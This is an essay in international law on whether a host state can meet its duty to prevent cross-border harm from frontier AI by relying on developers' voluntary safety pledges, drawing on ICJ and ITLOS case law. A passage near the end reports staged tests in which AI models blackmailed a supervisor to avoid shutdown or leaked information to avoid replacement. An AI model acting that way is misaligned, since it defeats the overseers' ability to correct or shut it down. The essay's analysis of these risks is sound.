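# Can a State Meet Its Duty to Prevent AI Harm by Relying on Voluntary Industry Commitments?

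## What is a state's duty to prevent harm by private companies?

Under international law, a state must take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. This duty of prevention covers the activities of private companies as well as those of the government. International courts have developed it mostly in disputes over pollution.

The duty matters for artificial intelligence because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable systems. Some of the harms people fear from those systems, such as an automated cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, would cross borders. Much of the protection against these harms consists of promises the companies have made. Whether a government may rely on those promises alone depends on what the duty requires.

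### From a smelter to a general rule

The usual starting point is *Trail Smelter*, an arbitration between the United States and Canada that ended in 1941. A privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, gave off sulphur dioxide that drifted over the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. The arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that injures a neighbour by fumes, provided that the case is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". Canada did not own the plant, but the rule applied because Canada had permitted the smelter to operate on its territory. The arbitrators also set limits on how the smelter could run.

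Eight years later, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, stated the duty more broadly in *Corfu Channel*. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. It declared that every state has an obligation not to let its territory "knowingly" be used for acts against the rights of other states. This wording isn't limited to environmental harm, which is one reason lawyers cite it when they want to extend the duty to something new. The Court also said that control over territory does not by itself prove that a government knew what was happening there. It inferred that Albania knew about the mines from Albania's close watch on the strait.

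In *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion on whether international law ever allows the threat or use of nuclear weapons, the ICJ recognised that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas that belong to no state. *Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned Uruguay's decision to let foreign companies build pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. Argentina complained of pollution and said Uruguay had gone ahead without proper notice. The Court described prevention as a customary rule under which a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. Customary rules bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The Court held that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate, but did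 not find that it had failed in its duty to prevent pollution.

The ICJ itself connected these four decisions in July 2025, when it answered a question from the General Assembly about climate change (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). Some governments had argued that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, like the fumes in *Trail Smelter*, and so did not apply to a global process with countless sources. The Court rejected this argument, relying on what it had said in 1996. It also confirmed that a risk of significant future harm is enough to trigger the duty, whereas the *Trail Smelter* arbitrators in 1941 had required proof of an injury.

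The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for drafting and developing international law, also spent more than two decades on the subject. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), written by the commission's former special rapporteur on the topic, recounts that history. The commission took up the topic in 1978 to address lawful activities, such as running a hazardous plant, that may harm neighbouring states. Its first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, conceded that state practice offered no simple formula, but he found that it consistently recognised a duty to other states to contain dangers arising on a state's own territory. By 1994 the commission had turned this duty into specific tasks, including authorising risky activities in advance, assessing their risks and notifying the states they might affect. It finished the articles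 in 2001. They are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them, but the ICJ cites the commission's commentary on them when it explains how much care a state owes.

### Effort and outcome

International lawyers distinguish obligations of result, which a state breaches if it fails to bring about a particular outcome, from obligations of conduct, which require it to make the effort that the situation requires. The Paris Agreement on climate change contains both. A government must prepare and submit a national climate plan, which is an obligation of result. It must then use its best efforts to carry out the plan, which is an obligation of conduct, so a missed target does not by itself prove a breach.

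The duty of prevention is an obligation of conduct, so a state that took every reasonable precaution has kept its duty even if a disaster happens anyway. Courts judge the state's effort by a standard of care called "due diligence." *Doing the Utmost* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), a commentary on the recent climate opinions, stresses that due diligence is not a duty in its own right, although several governments had told the ICJ that it was. The standard applies only where there is an underlying obligation, such as the duty to prevent significant harm.

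An obligation of conduct can be strict. The ICJ observed that neither obligations of conduct nor obligations of result are automatically more onerous. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which interprets the UN's convention on the oceans, held in 2024 that a duty of due diligence can be "highly demanding" and does not depend largely on the state's own discretion, so a government cannot meet it just by judging its own efforts sufficient.

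It is less settled whether a careless state breaches the duty before anything has gone wrong. In *The Advisory Opinion of ITLOS on Climate Change*, the tribunal's president, Heidar (2025), explained that compliance depends on a state's conduct, not on the result. On that view, negligence is a breach even if no harm follows. But Pemmaraju records that when Julio Barbosa, Quentin-Baxter's successor at the commission, worked on the draft articles, he would have let an affected state seek redress only once the failure had led to harm. The difference matters in practice for any danger whose first serious accident might also be the worst.

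### The company's act and the state's omission

Broadly, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, not for everything that happens in its territory. A company's act does not become the state's just because the company is headquartered, pays taxes or holds a licence there.

The state can still be responsible for what it failed to do about the company. The ICJ drew this distinction most starkly in a case unrelated to business. Bosnia sued Serbia in 1993, during the Bosnian war, and the case later included the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than seven thousand men and boys. In 2007 the Court found that the killings were not Serbia's acts, because Serbia had not directed or controlled them. It also found that Serbia had broken its own obligation under the Genocide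 Convention to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the killers and had not tried to use it. In its climate opinion, the ICJ took its account of conduct and result from that judgment. A state need not succeed, but it must employ "all means reasonably available" to prevent the harm so far as possible.

The same reasoning carries over to companies. On climate change, as the commentary in Verfassungsblog sets out, the ICJ held that a state may be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence over the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction, and the question of attributing those emissions to the state then does not arise. The government's own performance is on trial. An injured state would not have to show that the government wanted the harm or had any hand in it. It would have to show that the government knew of the danger, or should have known, and did not do what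 could reasonably be expected of it. (How far that expectation includes passing and enforcing laws is a matter on which the courts have used some quite specific language.)

### How much care is enough

The standard varies with the danger and the state. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, names six factors that affect it: what the state knows, what it can do, how much control it has over the source of the harm, how great the risk is, how severe the harm would be, and how vulnerable the people or interests at stake are. The courts group these factors differently but consider much the same ones.

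The duty arises only where there is a risk of significant harm. Both courts assess that risk by looking at probability and severity together, so an unlikely event can count if it would be serious enough. The ICJ then uses the same two factors to set the level of care, so the more likely and serious the harm, the more a state has to do.

Good evidence that harm is coming raises the standard of due diligence. A lack of evidence does not lower it much, because the ICJ expects states to seek out the science they need to judge a risk. Only a state without the resources to obtain that science, or to act on it, may have an excuse. The Court also endorsed an earlier ITLOS ruling that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Under this precautionary approach, a lack of certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures when the possible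 damage is serious or irreversible.

A state's duty is harder to define when the company understands the danger and the government does not. The commission argued about this for years with the Bhopal gas disaster in mind. A chemical plant in India, controlled and managed by the American corporation Union Carbide, had leaked with catastrophic results. In 1989 Barbosa proposed that a state should be accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" that an activity carried an appreciable risk of harm across borders. He later proposed presuming that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise. According to Pemmaraju, this did not address the concerns of many developing countries, which were growing fast in partnership with foreign multinationals and often could not check the risks those firms brought. Their complaint was fair, but a rich state that is also the company's home has much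 less basis for making it.

The law treats capability in general in roughly this way. Under the commission's commentary, which the ICJ quoted with approval, a state with a well-developed economy and highly evolved systems of government is expected to take more care than a less well-placed state. A poorer state must still use the means it has. The ICJ added that more is required of a state as its capacity grows, and that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption.

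The strictest standard on this sliding scale is the one the courts call "stringent". The tribunal applied it to greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 because they carry "high risks of serious and irreversible harm" to the oceans, according to the operative part of its opinion, reproduced in ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024). Heidar pointed out that the tribunal considered how foreseeable the harm was as well as how severe. The tribunal also thought the standard could be even stricter where pollution crosses into another state. The ICJ normally judges diligence case by case, but in 2025 it set a general level for climate change, calling for a heightened degree of vigilance, because the character of the risk was "indisputably established".

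The stringent standard therefore rested on both the gravity of climate harm and the strength of the science. If a danger would be catastrophic but experts still dispute its likelihood, the scientific support is only partial, and a lawyer arguing for the stringent standard would have to rely on precaution to make up the difference. The standard leaves a state fewer acceptable excuses, but neither court said how much stricter it is than ordinary diligence or listed the specific steps it requires.

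### What the courts' opinions are worth

Much of this law comes from advisory opinions, which are courts' answers to legal questions from bodies entitled to ask them. The General Assembly can request one from the ICJ under the UN Charter. The question to ITLOS came from the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law, whose founding agreement authorises it to ask. These proceedings have no defendant, and the opinions are not legally binding.

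An advisory opinion still carries weight because it states what the court takes existing law to be. A government may ignore the opinion, but if the court is right, the rule binds it anyway, and the court will probably start from the same reading in any later dispute. The sentence about the environment in *Nuclear Weapons* was only advisory, but the ICJ relied on it in a binding judgment in *Pulp Mills*. The ICJ also cited ITLOS when it called the climate standard stringent. BusinessLIVE's *Maritime tribunal finds states are legally obliged to cut greenhouse emissions* (2024) said the 2024 opinion should provide a precedent for cases elsewhere. That is right as a prediction, though international law has no formal doctrine of binding precedent.

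The judges were answering questions about greenhouse gases, so their general remarks on diligence apply to other fields more readily than their findings on climate do. Whether the duty covers AI at all must be argued separately. The United States, as Down To Earth noted, has not ratified the convention that ITLOS was interpreting, so what ITLOS said about that treaty does not bind the United States as treaty law. The ICJ's account of customary law is the relevant one for the United States, since customary obligations, as the ICJ put it, are the same for all states.

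### Where pledges come in

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI developer's host state is the state whose jurisdiction the developer works under. A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a developer makes publicly and that no law requires it to make or keep. The most detailed commitments are usually safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

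Voluntary commitments may well do good. A company that tests carefully and holds back a dangerous model makes people safer, including people in other countries, whether or not any government asked it to. But the duty of prevention falls on the host state, and a court would examine that state's own conduct. If a company's faults are not automatically attributed to the state, it is hard to see why its precautions should be. A government that has negotiated the commitments and checks whether companies keep them can at least cite some conduct of its own, while one that has only read about them has much less to cite.

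The legal question is therefore whether a host state that leaves the gravest risks of frontier AI to developers' pledges can count those pledges as its own due diligence. This is separate from whether the pledges are useful.

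## Does the duty apply to frontier AI?

No court has applied the duty of prevention to AI, and no treaty does so expressly. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its drafters did not specifically address the risk of human extinction. Anyone who wants to hold a host state to the duty has to argue from older, more general law.

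Lawyers have proposed four legal bases for applying the duty to frontier AI: the ICJ's rule in *Corfu Channel* about the use of a state's territory, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm, the human right to life, and a set of overlapping duties that some scholars find in the law on cyber operations. Each has a gap, but together they make a good case that the duty covers serious attacks and accidents involving AI that cross borders. The case is weaker for loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct a powerful AI system.

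### A rule about territory

The *Corfu Channel* rule does not depend on the tool that someone uses to violate another state's rights. In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) apply it to AI on the basis that international obligations are technology-neutral. The ICJ reasoned similarly in 1996, when it applied rules of warfare to nuclear weapons even though the rules predated them.

A more specific body of law can displace a general rule, but the ICJ does not readily assume that it has. In the climate case, some governments argued that the climate treaties were a carefully negotiated bargain that had displaced customary law. The Court rejected this argument because it found neither an actual inconsistency between the treaties and custom nor a discernible intention to exclude custom. There is very little treaty law on AI that could displace the customary duty to prevent harm.

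Coco and Dias argue that a state breaches the territorial rule if it knew or should have known of the harmful act and failed to take reasonable steps within its capacity. They give the example of companies in one state using facial recognition on ethnic groups in another, when the developers had not trained the software to recognise those groups. Because AI's failures in situations outside its training are well documented, they reason, the first state should have known that the software might fail. This is a broad reading of "should have known". In the Corfu Channel case, Albania was keeping watch on the strait where the mines lay. A court might similarly want evidence about the particular system, or at least that type of system, before holding that a government should have known.

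The main scholarly objection comes from McDonald (2019), then an assistant legal adviser at the British foreign ministry, who denies that international law contains any general obligation of due diligence. McDonald argues that a court must first identify a primary rule, meaning one that tells states what they must do, and then ask how much care it demands. On this reading, Albania's duty to warn shipping came from the rule about territory, together with considerations of humanity and the freedom of navigation. The ICJ based its decision in *Pulp Mills* on a river treaty between two neighbours and on environmental custom. In the Bosnian genocide case, it expressly declined to lay down general law for all duties of prevention, because their content varies with their wording and the acts to be prevented.

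McDonald also has the practical worry that governments may do less careful checking if lawyers recast all of it as legal obligation. Governments do a good deal of it as a matter of policy, without asking whether the law requires it. A government that tests AI models voluntarily might become warier of doing so if the testing would later count as proof that it owed a duty.

The argument weakens the case for applying the duty to AI less than it might seem to. Coco and Dias also treat due diligence as a standard of care that belongs to other rules, and McDonald lists the rule about territory among those that bound Albania. But under McDonald's approach, a claimant must name the right that an AI-enabled act would violate. McDonald quotes the international lawyer Sarah Heathcote, who distinguishes rights from interests. States owe each other diligence over established rights, such as the right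 of passage that the British warships were exercising. A government that lets its banks collapse and sets off a financial crisis abroad has hurt other states' interests, but it may not have infringed their rights.

By that test, many AI harms fall outside the rule, because no foreign state has an established right that its workers keep their jobs or that its stock market remain stable. The harm would fall within the rule if an AI agent disabled hospitals in another country or an engineered pathogen killed people there, because a state has well-recognised rights over its territory and in the protection of its nationals.

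The warning in the genocide case has also lost some of its force, since the ICJ reused that judgment's account of effort and result when it addressed climate change. The warning still limits what a lawyer can borrow from the case, because the requirement to make a real effort carries over easily to other fields but the particular measures may not.

### The precedent of cyberspace

Cyber operations are the closest thing to a test case, because governments have argued for years about whether the territorial rule applies to them. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) surveyed that debate in an earlier paper, *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, and concluded that lawyers had wasted effort looking for a single cyber rule. In their view, a "patchwork" of existing duties already applies online: the territorial rule, the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, the duty to protect human rights, and the duties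 that protect civilians in armed conflict. Because these duties are general, they apply to cyberspace unless states have made an exception, and Coco and de Souza Dias found no evidence of one.

They could point to a fair amount of support. France, Japan, the Netherlands and a dozen other states had made statements accepting some version of the duty. Finland's ambassador told a UN working group in 2020 that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to cause serious harm abroad, "whether using ICTs [information and communication technologies] or otherwise". The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reached a similar view.

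Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have rejected or questioned this duty for cyber operations, and there is a good argument for their position. In 2015 a UN group of government experts adopted a sentence almost identical to one in the *Corfu Channel* judgment, but wrote that states "should not" knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, and labelled the sentence a voluntary, non-binding norm. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report by consensus. It would be odd for states to recommend this to one another if the law already required it. The best reply is that diplomats often accept weak wording to get everyone to agree, and a recommendation does not repeal an existing obligation.

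It also matters which states have doubts. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, a leading frontier developer. The United States has been ambiguous. In a 2011 strategy it accepted a duty to prevent cybercrime, but it listed "cybersecurity due diligence" among norms that were still emerging. When the ICJ decides whether a practice has become custom, it pays particular attention to the states that the rule specially affects. Those clearly include the host states of big technology companies, so their hesitation counts for more than their number suggests, although the states likely to be attacked are specially affected too.

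Supporters of the duty also disagree about how bad the harm must be. The *Tallinn Manual* experts required "serious adverse consequences", and the Dutch government took a similar position. Coco and de Souza Dias think the experts borrowed this threshold from the law on transboundary harm. They read *Corfu Channel* as requiring an act contrary to another state's rights, but not physical damage. Briefly defacing a minor government website would not count, but shutting down financial services might. Supporters would disagree about an AI agent that entered a foreign company's computers and left without breaking anything.

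Some writers have extended the cyber argument to AI agents, which are systems that can act online without constant human supervision. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on AI policy, write that states "arguably" must take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. The duty they describe covers malfunctions and misuse, and it protects companies and individuals abroad as well as governments. But they see a difficulty, because states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm and an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

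Coco and Dias draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argue that if everyone knows these systems behave unpredictably, a government should expect some of them to fail. The two views are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes foreseeing a kind of harm from foreseeing a particular event. A government with explosives factories on its territory cannot predict which one will blow up, or when, but nobody thinks this excuses it from taking precautions.

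### Harm through physical consequences

The commission's 2001 articles seem to suit AI better in some respects, but they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. They deal with lawful but hazardous activities, which describes most AI development. They cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, and "significant" harm need only be more than detectable. The commission also expects a state to keep up with technological change. It limited the articles to physical consequences to keep its project manageable, and particularly to leave out the damage that one country's economic policies may do to another.

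A broad reading of the articles would include AI that causes physical harm in another country, but a strict reading would require a physical link all the way from the activity to the damage, such as the fumes that crossed the border from the smelter at Trail and settled on crops. If a model running in one country helped someone in another to grow a dangerous virus, people would fall ill or die, but only information would have crossed the border, and a human choice would stand between the model and the harm. If an AI agent opened the gates of a foreign dam by itself, people would drown without any such choice intervening, but still only a signal would have crossed the border.

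Coco and Dias reply that the wider customary duty is not so narrow. They quote the commission's first rapporteur, Quentin-Baxter, who wrote in 1983 that there had never been any intention to confine it to ecological questions. This is good evidence that the duty extends beyond the environment, but it is weak evidence against the physical limit, because Quentin-Baxter described the topic in the same sentence as covering "physical uses of territory". Their evidence from past practice is more useful, since they find concern there with lost revenue, the cost of relocating people, and even anxiety about possible nuclear damage.

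They also cite treaties that deal with harmful signals. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union obliges its members to stop electrical installations from disrupting other members' telecommunications. A 1936 convention on broadcasting obliges states to prevent transmissions that incite war. A sceptic could say that states needed these treaties because no general rule already imposed these obligations.

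Still, the articles are not the whole of the law, and the limit the commission set for its own project does not show that customary law has the same limit. The articles are probably best used as a guide to how much care a state owes once another rule has established the duty. They may apply directly to an attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen, where the damage itself would be physical.

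### The right to life

The boldest argument for a duty to regulate AI is based on human rights. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states must act against the risk of human extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about whether that risk is real. They first try to show that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, no longer confined to the environment, and then connect it to the right to life.

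The right to life has two sides. It forbids a state to take life arbitrarily, but this prohibition binds only the state and its agents, so it does not reach a private AI company. It also obliges a state to protect life against others, and here companies come in. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, set out its reading of the right in General Comment 36 in 2018. In the committee's view, a state must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private persons and companies. It must also see to it that companies based on its territory respect the right when their activities have a direct and foreseeable impact on lives abroad. (Human rights courts have gone into some detail about what such protection has to contain.)

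Of the four routes, this one comes closest to a ready-made duty to control private AI developers. But the committee's comments carry authority without binding states, and the United States, which ratified the treaty in 1992, maintains that it owes obligations only to people who are within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. That objection matters less for a catastrophe that killed everyone, because the victims would include people in the United States, whom it accepts a duty to protect. It would apply in full to an attack that killed only people abroad.

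The precautionary half of the argument is weaker. Druzin and colleagues show that states have used precaution in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and in trade rules on food safety. They also stress that the Rio Declaration of 1992, the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, put human beings at the centre of its concerns. But they acknowledge the authorities on the other side. The appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said in 1998 that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still lacked "authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel found no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised the principle as general or customary law.

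The ICJ has since given precaution a modest role, as a guiding principle for interpreting other rules, in the text of its climate opinion circulated by the United Nations. Precaution is not a standalone obligation within the climate treaties, and under customary law it "guides States" in determining what their duty to prevent significant harm requires. It can therefore make an existing duty more demanding, but it probably cannot create one. For AI, the duty must first come from the right to life or the rule about territory.

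Druzin and colleagues would also reverse the burden of proof, so that no company could put an AI system on the market until it had shown that the system's effects, including any threat to human existence, were fully understood. Christopher Weeramantry, a dissenting ICJ judge, once defended this kind of reversal because the party that creates a danger usually holds most of the information about it. That is true of frontier AI developers. But the ICJ refused to read such a reversal into the treaty at issue in *Pulp Mills*, and Druzin and colleagues concede that the idea still lacks enough international support.

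### How far the climate opinions reach

A government's best argument against applying the duty to frontier AI is that climate change was a much easier case for the judges. The ICJ was applying a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and a cyberattack on a bank does not harm the environment in any ordinary sense. ITLOS was interpreting a specific treaty about the sea. Both courts could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports the ICJ treated as the best available science, and much of the harm had already begun.

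Treaties also helped define what the climate duty requires. The ICJ held that a state which complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties has probably mostly met its customary duty as well. AI has no comparable treaties, so a court would have little to measure a government's performance against. On this view, a judge who applied the climate opinions to AI would be making new law.

Much of this is correct, and a court could not set a stringent general standard for AI just because it had set one for greenhouse gases. But the ICJ traced the environmental duty to the broader principle in *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines and warships, rather than starting from the climate treaties or the IPCC. That principle would still hold without the climate opinions.

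AI is also easier in one respect than the case before the ICJ, because an attack by a single AI system would usually have a traceable developer in a known country, much like the smelter at Trail. The ICJ had to explain how a state could owe a duty over a harm that every country causes together, and it answered that a risk can exist even where nobody can work out each state's share. Responsibility for an AI attack would be less clear if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Someone in a third country could then run the model, and the original host state's responsibility would have to rest on having allowed the release.

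### A small chance of a very large harm

If the duty applies, a court would still have to decide whether a given AI activity is risky enough to trigger it. The ICJ weighs the probability and severity of harm together, among other factors, and includes risks that present activities may pose in the long term. It also held that courts should determine objectively whether such a risk exists, so a government's own denial of the risk does not settle the question.

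A low probability of harm does not by itself release a state from its duty, because severity matters too. Suppose a chemical plant has a one-in-ten chance each year of a leak that would kill 10 people across the border. The expected toll is one death a year. Now suppose an AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would kill a million people abroad. The disaster is a thousand times less likely than the leak, but its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, so the AI system is the greater risk when severity and probability are considered together. These numbers are invented, no court calculates risk this way, and the judges named other factors too.

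Nobody knows the probability for AI. Suppose some experts put the chance of the same disaster at one in 1,000 and others at one in ten million. The expected toll then ranges from 1,000 deaths a year to one death every ten years. The AI system is far more dangerous than the chemical plant at the top of that range and safer at the bottom. Under a precautionary approach, a government should not treat this disagreement as a reason to do nothing, but the approach does not help it decide which estimate to believe.

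Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size has another weakness. If the imagined harm is large enough, any probability above zero will seem to require action, and a state would have to guard against every disaster anyone could imagine. Druzin and colleagues come close to this reasoning when they build their case on general agreement that the risk of extinction from AI is "non-zero". The courts' test of "plausible indications" is firmer because it requires some evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the danger exists.

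Critics of AI regulation think even this asks too much. John McGinnis, whose argument Druzin and colleagues set out, holds that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while experts do not agree that it poses an existential risk at all. He concludes that governments should wait until they know more. Waiting is reasonable when mistakes can be corrected, but it is much harder to defend when the first serious mistake could be final. McGinnis relies on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of precaution, but Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

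The law gives some weight to cost, because the Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective" measures. In the invented example, a safety measure that halved the risk would prevent 500 expected deaths a year on the highest estimate and one death every twenty years on the lowest. A cheap measure would be worth taking across most of that range, but a ban on developing AI would need much better evidence.

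### What a host state knows in late 2026

All four routes depend in some way on what the government knows or ought to know. The AI counterpart of the IPCC's work is the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, published in February 2026, treats AI-assisted cyberattacks as a present problem and records wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is. The United Nations has also decided to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI. Neither has anything like the IPCC's decades of accumulated evidence.

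A government can also learn from developers' own tests. Just Security cites a report by the American developer Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4, in a fictional scenario, blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its own shutdown. Several models that Anthropic tested in fictional scenarios also resorted to blackmail and leaked information, either to avoid replacement or to achieve their goals.

For cyberattacks, the experts' report matters more than these tests. Now that it has described AI-assisted attacks as a present problem, a government can hardly say that it had no reason to expect them. Under *Corfu Channel*, the report is good evidence of what a host state should know. The tests show that an agent may do harm that nobody asked it to do, which partly answers the concern that agents are too unpredictable for anyone to foresee what they might do. But the tests were staged, so they do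 not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. This evidence also does not establish that any state has already breached its duty. An injured state would still have to point to serious cross-border harm and to reasonable steps that the host state had failed to take.

The tests bear more directly on loss of control, because shutting a system down is one of the main ways people control it, and in them a model tried to prevent that. But blackmailing a character in an invented story is very different from defeating a real attempt to shut a system down.

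The results probably count as a plausible indication of danger, though they do not show that loss of control is likely. A host state already knows enough about AI-assisted cyberattacks for an ordinary duty of care to apply. It also has a warning about loss of control, and the ICJ expects a state to investigate how serious such a warning is if it has the means.

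## Did ITLOS and the ICJ require binding rules for private actors?

If a host state owes a duty over frontier AI, developers' pledges can satisfy it only if the duty does not require law. In their climate opinions, ITLOS and the ICJ both required binding rules for private companies that emit greenhouse gases, and the ICJ described the general duty of prevention in terms that would require such rules for other dangerous activities too. But neither court said how much law is enough, and a government could use some of their wording to argue that it needs very little. That argument depends on a few sentences, and in places on the difference between "must" and "may".

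### Rules for a pulp mill

Both courts built on a paragraph in *Pulp Mills*, where the ICJ (2010) interpreted a 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay. Each country had agreed to prevent pollution of their shared river by "prescribing appropriate rules" and measures. The Court called this an obligation to act with due diligence over all activities under a country's jurisdiction and control. It said a country must adopt appropriate rules and measures, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them.

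The ICJ said that a country would be responsible if it failed to take all appropriate measures to enforce "its relevant regulations" on an operator. A country can only enforce regulations if it has them, and it would be odd if having none left it better off than a country that enforced its regulations badly.

Uruguay had a 1979 decree on water quality, and its environment ministry had attached conditions to the mill's authorisation. Uruguay also told the Court that it had required the mill to meet the standards of the best available technology. So the Court never had to decide whether Uruguay could have relied instead on a public promise by the mill's owner to use that technology. The river might have been just as clean under such a promise, but Uruguay could not have shown the Court any rule it had adopted, and it would have had little means of holding the owner to the promise.

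On a narrower question, the ICJ held that information from the private operators could not replace the information that Uruguay itself owed under the treaty. By the same logic, a developer that publishes its safety tests does not fulfill any duty its government may have to warn other states.

*Pulp Mills* is a weak precedent because the treaty in that case explicitly required rules. The Court relied on this, and noted that other clauses forbade the two countries to relax the technical requirements or penalties in their legal systems, which implied that they would have some. For fifteen years, a government could therefore argue that the need for rules came from this particular treaty and not from due diligence in general. That argument became much harder to make in July 2025, when the ICJ used its description of due diligence from *Pulp Mills* to explain what the term means under customary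 law.

### ITLOS and the "national system"

ITLOS (2024) was more specific than the phrase "rules and measures". In paragraph 235 of its climate opinion, the tribunal said that a diligent state must set up a "national system" to regulate the activity, with legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make the system work. The tribunal did not present this as new, and it quoted *Pulp Mills* in support.

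In the next paragraph it said that the obligation is "particularly relevant" where private persons or entities carry out most of the activities in question, with greenhouse gas emissions as a primary example. Frontier AI fits this description closely, because private companies do most of the work.

*A Corporate Accountability “Turn” in International Climate Litigation* (Peel, 2026) highlights two later passages that support the same conclusion. The first requires states to ensure that non-state actors under their jurisdiction or control "comply with such ...", meaning the measures the state has taken to protect the sea. The second requires a state to assess beforehand the effects of any planned activity under its jurisdiction, public or private, that may cause substantial marine pollution. Companies often prepare these assessments themselves, but the state must ensure that they are carried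 out.

ITLOS accepted that the law of the sea convention lets each state determine which measures are necessary. But it added that these are not "whatever measures States deem necessary", because a court can judge necessity objectively. It later said that due diligence does not depend largely on a state's discretion. A government may prefer a licensing agency to a criminal statute, for example, but a court can still find the agency too weak.

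### "Must" and "may include"

The ICJ made what ITLOS had said about a treaty part of its own account of a customary duty that binds every state, so the ICJ's version is the one that matters for the United States. In paragraph 281 of its climate opinion, in the text circulated by the United Nations, the ICJ began with the duty to use all available means to prevent significant damage to other states' environments. It continued, "This means that States must", and then quoted the ITLOS sentence about a national system with legislation and an enforcement mechanism.

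Paragraph 281 also applies beyond climate change. The Court introduced it as one of several elements that help determine what due diligence requires in a particular situation, "including in the context of climate change". It turned to climate specifically only in paragraph 282, where it said that appropriate measures include regulation designed to achieve deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions. It added that these measures "must regulate the conduct of public and private operators" and be accompanied by effective enforcement and monitoring.

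A careful lawyer would therefore rely on paragraph 281 for AI and treat paragraph 282 as an illustration. This weakens the argument only slightly, because paragraph 281 calls for the legislation and enforcement "necessary to regulate the activities in question". If private companies carry out those activities, it is hard to see how a state could regulate the activities without regulating the companies.

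But the Court had used weaker language earlier in the same opinion. The Paris Agreement requires each party to pursue domestic measures that aim to achieve its own climate plan. In paragraph 253, the Court said that these measures "may include putting in place a national system", and it listed the same components, including legislation. A defender of voluntary commitments could point out that the Court was discussing the same gases and called the standard of diligence "stringent" in both passages, yet made legislation sound optional in this one. The Court also treated compliance with the climate treaties as good evidence of compliance with custom, so if a state can comply with the Paris Agreement without legislating, perhaps it can comply with custom that way too.

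The most natural explanation for the difference is that the Court was following two different texts. The Paris Agreement calls for "domestic mitigation measures" and leaves their form open, so a party might build public railways or subsidise heat pumps. The customary duty is to prevent activities from causing harm, and states usually control what other people do through regulation. According to the United Nations text, states also do not fulfil their customary obligations simply by complying with the treaties. Even under the Paris Agreement, the measures must be "reasonably capable" of achieving the state's targets, and diligence extends to what private actors do.

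The contrast probably helps the case for binding rules, since the Court described legislation as one option among several elsewhere but not when discussing custom. It is limited evidence, though, because the Court did not comment on the difference, and fifteen judges agreeing on a text of 457 paragraphs may not have considered every choice of verb.

The procedural parts of the duty also depend on some law existing. Due diligence can require a state to assess the risks of a planned activity and to notify and consult the states it might affect. The Court repeated its view from *Pulp Mills* that each state determines what an environmental impact assessment must contain "in its domestic legislation or in the authorization process for the project". A state with neither would have nowhere to set out what an assessment must contain.

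### Responsibility for failing to legislate

Paragraph 428 of the ICJ's opinion is the closest either court came to saying that a state can break international law by not legislating. The ICJ explained there that a state can be at fault over private emissions that are not attributed to it, because its obligations include one "to regulate the activities of private actors as a matter of due diligence". For example, the court said, a state may be responsible for a lack of diligence if it did not take "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit what private companies under its jurisdiction emit.

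The Court qualified this sentence with "may", "for example" and "necessary", but "may" has a different sense here than in paragraph 253. The Court was explaining when a state could be responsible, which always depends on the facts, and was not giving states a list of options. The preceding paragraph also mentioned fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences, so a government may be at fault for what it encourages as well as for what it neglects.

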